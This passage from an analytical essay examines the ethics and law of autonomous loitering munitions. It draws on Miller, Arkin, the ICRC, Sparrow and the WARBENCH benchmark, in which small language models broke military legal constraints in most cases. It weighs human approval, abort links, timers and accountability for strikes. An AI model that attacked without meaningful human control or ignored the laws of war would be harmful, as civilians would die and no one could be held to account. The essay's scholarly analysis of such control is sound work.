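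This answer works well for errors that a reasonable check would have caught, but less well when everyone performed their duties and the error happened anyway. Miller replies that people who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible for the harm if they ignored the risk and deployed it. That seems right, but their fault is taking a risk, and "should have known" is generally not enough to convict anyone of a war crime. If the risk was small and the army had good reason to take it, there may be nobody to blame. The same is true of many accidents with ordinary weapons, so this part of the gap existed before autonomous weapons, though autonomy enlarges it.

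New roles can also be unfair. For example, an army could make a junior officer responsible for the software without giving that officer the training or authority to reject it. To prevent this, Miller requires institutions to design both roles and technology so that people can exercise moral judgement responsibly. A log can support such roles by recording who approved what, but it cannot create them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that CCW states have affirmed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

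### Which weapons Miller would allow

Miller considers some weapons with autonomous functions acceptable. His judgment of each depends on what people can still do once a mission is under way.

| What people can do | Example | Miller's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each target and each attack | Software finds a hidden vehicle in a forest, and an analyst checks it before the commander orders an attack | Permissible in principle, and preferable wherever it works |
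| Override each attack, with enough time and information to judge it | A delay before each strike allows an informed veto | Permissible in principle |
| Override the whole response, but not judge each attacker separately | A squadron of crewed aircraft attacks a warship, with no civilians present | Justifiable in some circumstances |
| Override the attack physically, but too quickly for an informed judgement | A suicide pilot is about to destroy much of a city, and shooting at the pilot may harm civilians nearby | Justifiable in some circumstances, but a more acute dilemma |
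| Nothing after activation | The munition searches without a link | Prohibited |

These verdicts apply only in war, and Miller would not allow such weapons for ordinary policing. He does not automatically rule out a weapon whose software learns if, for example, the software does not learn during a mission and the weapon has a small warhead and a short range and operates where there are no civilians.

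The munition with a working abort link would fall in one of the first two rows. An air-defence vehicle will often stay in place while the munition circles, so a person usually has time to approve the strike, and Miller's preference for such approval would apply. Miller also distinguishes the autonomy a weapon's design allows from the autonomy it has in use. If jamming cuts the link, nobody can override a munition designed for human supervision, so it should presumably break off its attack.

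The suicide pilot case is the weakest part of the scheme. An operator who can press an override but cannot make an informed judgement has little more influence than one with no override. The real justification is the number of lives at stake, and the judgement comes from the commanders who decided beforehand to switch the system on. If their earlier judgement is enough over a city, it is less obvious why it could never be enough for a munition without a communications link in an empty desert.

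### If machines follow the rules better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* challenges the demand for human judgement itself. Arkin expects machines to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He argues that a robot can wait when it is unsure, because it need not shoot first to save itself. It feels no fear or anger. It can quickly combine information from many sensors, and it need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as stressed people sometimes do. It could also report crimes committed by the soldiers it works beside.

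Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants, such as by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought that noncombatants deserved respectful treatment. Asked whether they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not say yes. This is a serious objection to insisting on human judgement, which could lead to more civilian deaths if machines really would do better.

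The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it concerns assaults, property damage and failure to report other people's crimes. The munition would replace a different kind of decision, usually one made by a pilot or an artillery officer some distance from the target. A fair comparison would give trained people and the machine the same pictures, orders and time. Arkin also lists "daunting problems" that remain, including telling combatants from noncombatants and making clear who is responsible.

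More recent evidence is mixed. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading language models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, each annotated by experts in military law. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. The best closed models mostly respected the legal constraints, but small models that could run on battlefield equipment broke them in nearly 70% of cases. Performance fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to save memory or withheld information. Asking models to reason explicitly reduced violations, but it also takes more time.

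Newer models would probably do better, and small models tend to catch up with larger ones. The results already count against Miller's view that in all likelihood no measurable features correlate robustly with moral ones. A model that usually agrees with legal experts about human shields must be responding to something relevant, even if it does not understand why human shields matter. Miller could still say that a machine never acts for moral reasons, but benchmarks will not settle that claim because it is about what judgement is.

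Better machines would weaken the claim that software cannot supply legal judgement, at least for cases on which experts agree, but not the claim about accountability. Even if a system made half as many mistakes as soldiers do, someone would still have to explain the mistakes it did make.

Arkin's argument also supports a less radical design, in which the software and a person must both approve an attack. Suppose the software wrongly matches 1 truck in 100 and a person independently catches nine in ten of these mistakes. Only 1 truck in 1,000 would then be wrongly approved. This benefit disappears if automation bias leads the person to accept every match, and the second check will also stop some lawful attacks. But the design combines the software's lack of fear and anger with the person's understanding of context, without requiring proof that either is better overall.

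Letting a weapon hold fire on its own is also easier to defend than letting it attack on its own. Devitt asks whether a projectile should abort by itself if a child walks into the building it is about to hit, and thinks preventing the harm seems just. Few people who want human control would object to that. *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) says it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy human control requirements. This is less paradoxical if the limits apply mainly to starting an attack, since the weapon can still navigate, search and hold fire on its own.

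### If existing law already demands enough

Some governments reply that the law already requires distinction, proportionality and precautions with any weapon, and requires most states to review new ones. They argue that a separate standard of meaningful human control would only add confusion. The ICRC partly agrees, since it bases its recommended limits on existing law and says that a rigorous weapons review should already impose many of them.

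It argues that the reviews are insufficient because states disagree about which limits the law implies. A munition with no maximum search time could pass review in one country and fail in another. With a shared rule, manufacturers would at least know what to build. Landmines are a discouraging precedent for relying on general principles and modest restrictions. States restricted mines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996 and still found them inadequate for anti-personnel mines, which most states then banned in 1997.

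New rules will not arrive soon. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the November conference's final report. But the objection to new rules, if correct, would show only that states do not need a new treaty, not that technical measures are enough, since existing law places its duties on people. A timer is an instruction given before an attack, and the ICRC points out that such instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues.

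### Attacks on people

Other critics think that calling technical measures insufficient concedes too much to engineers. They argue that if it is wrong in itself for a machine to select a person to kill, better sensors and clearer roles cannot make it acceptable.

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that, even in war, people must acknowledge the personhood of those they fight, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with that relationship. When an autonomous weapon selects a soldier, Sparrow argues, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether that soldier should live or die. Amoroso and Tamburrini think Burri's comparison with a hunting lion misses this, because checking that someone is a lawful target is different from deciding to take that person's life. Scharre's team made the second kind of decision about the girl with the goats.

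One reply to the argument from dignity is that war has long included impersonal killing. An artillery crew that fires at a trench does not consider the individuals in it. Either most long-range fire is also disrespectful, or it is enough that a commander decided to attack those soldiers. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not reject all autonomous targeting, but they ask that life-and-death decisions be traceable to human intentions. This is easier when a commander has chosen a specific trench than when a weapon spends hours searching a region for anyone who looks like a fighter. The argument from dignity is therefore strongest against long searches for people. Those who hold it in its absolute form will reject this compromise however well a weapon performs in tests.

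The ICRC's case for banning weapons that target people includes legal arguments that do not depend on dignity. One concerns the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Using a swarm that could not recognise surrender or unconsciousness could violate this rule, because the swarm might keep attacking until everyone was dead. The ICRC also notes that states have often treated weapons against people more strictly than weapons against objects. They banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, so a similar ban would not rule out the munition.

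The line between people and objects is clearer in law than in ethics, however. The munition's target profile describes a vehicle, but a strike will probably kill the crew, so Sparrow's question about who decided that someone should die also applies to them. A designer who takes that question seriously would want a person to approve attacks on crewed vehicles and might accept more autonomy against missiles and uncrewed drones.

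### Which measures can meet which demands

For the munition, doctrine, operations and technical design can each meet part of every demand. The last column lists what they leave unmet even when an army uses all three together. It assumes that a strike on an air-defence vehicle can be acceptable at all. Someone who holds the absolute form of the argument from dignity would add that nothing in the table justifies an attack on people unless a person chooses them as targets.

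| Demand | Doctrine | Operations | Technical design | What remains unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee the effects | Train commanders in the weapon's limits; review new software versions | Check recent reconnaissance; keep the area small and the search short | Boundary, timer, frozen model and a clear record of test conditions | Certainty that the valley resembles the tests, especially if an enemy is trying to change it |
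| Judge this attack | Name the person who must judge it; exclude targets whose status depends on their use | Weigh the strike against the wider plan and the civilians nearby | Current pictures and updates; a target profile without buses | A fresh judgement if the target's surroundings or military value change after the last human decision |
| Intervene | Say who watches and when they must stop an attack | Assign enough supervisors and leave them time | Abort link; automatic break-off if the link fails | An informed decision when events move too fast, or when the weapon continues without a link |
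| Answer for the result | Attach duties and penalties to roles, with matching authority | Record who approved the launch and on what information | Protected log and a copy of the software | Criminal blame for harm that nobody intended or knew would happen |
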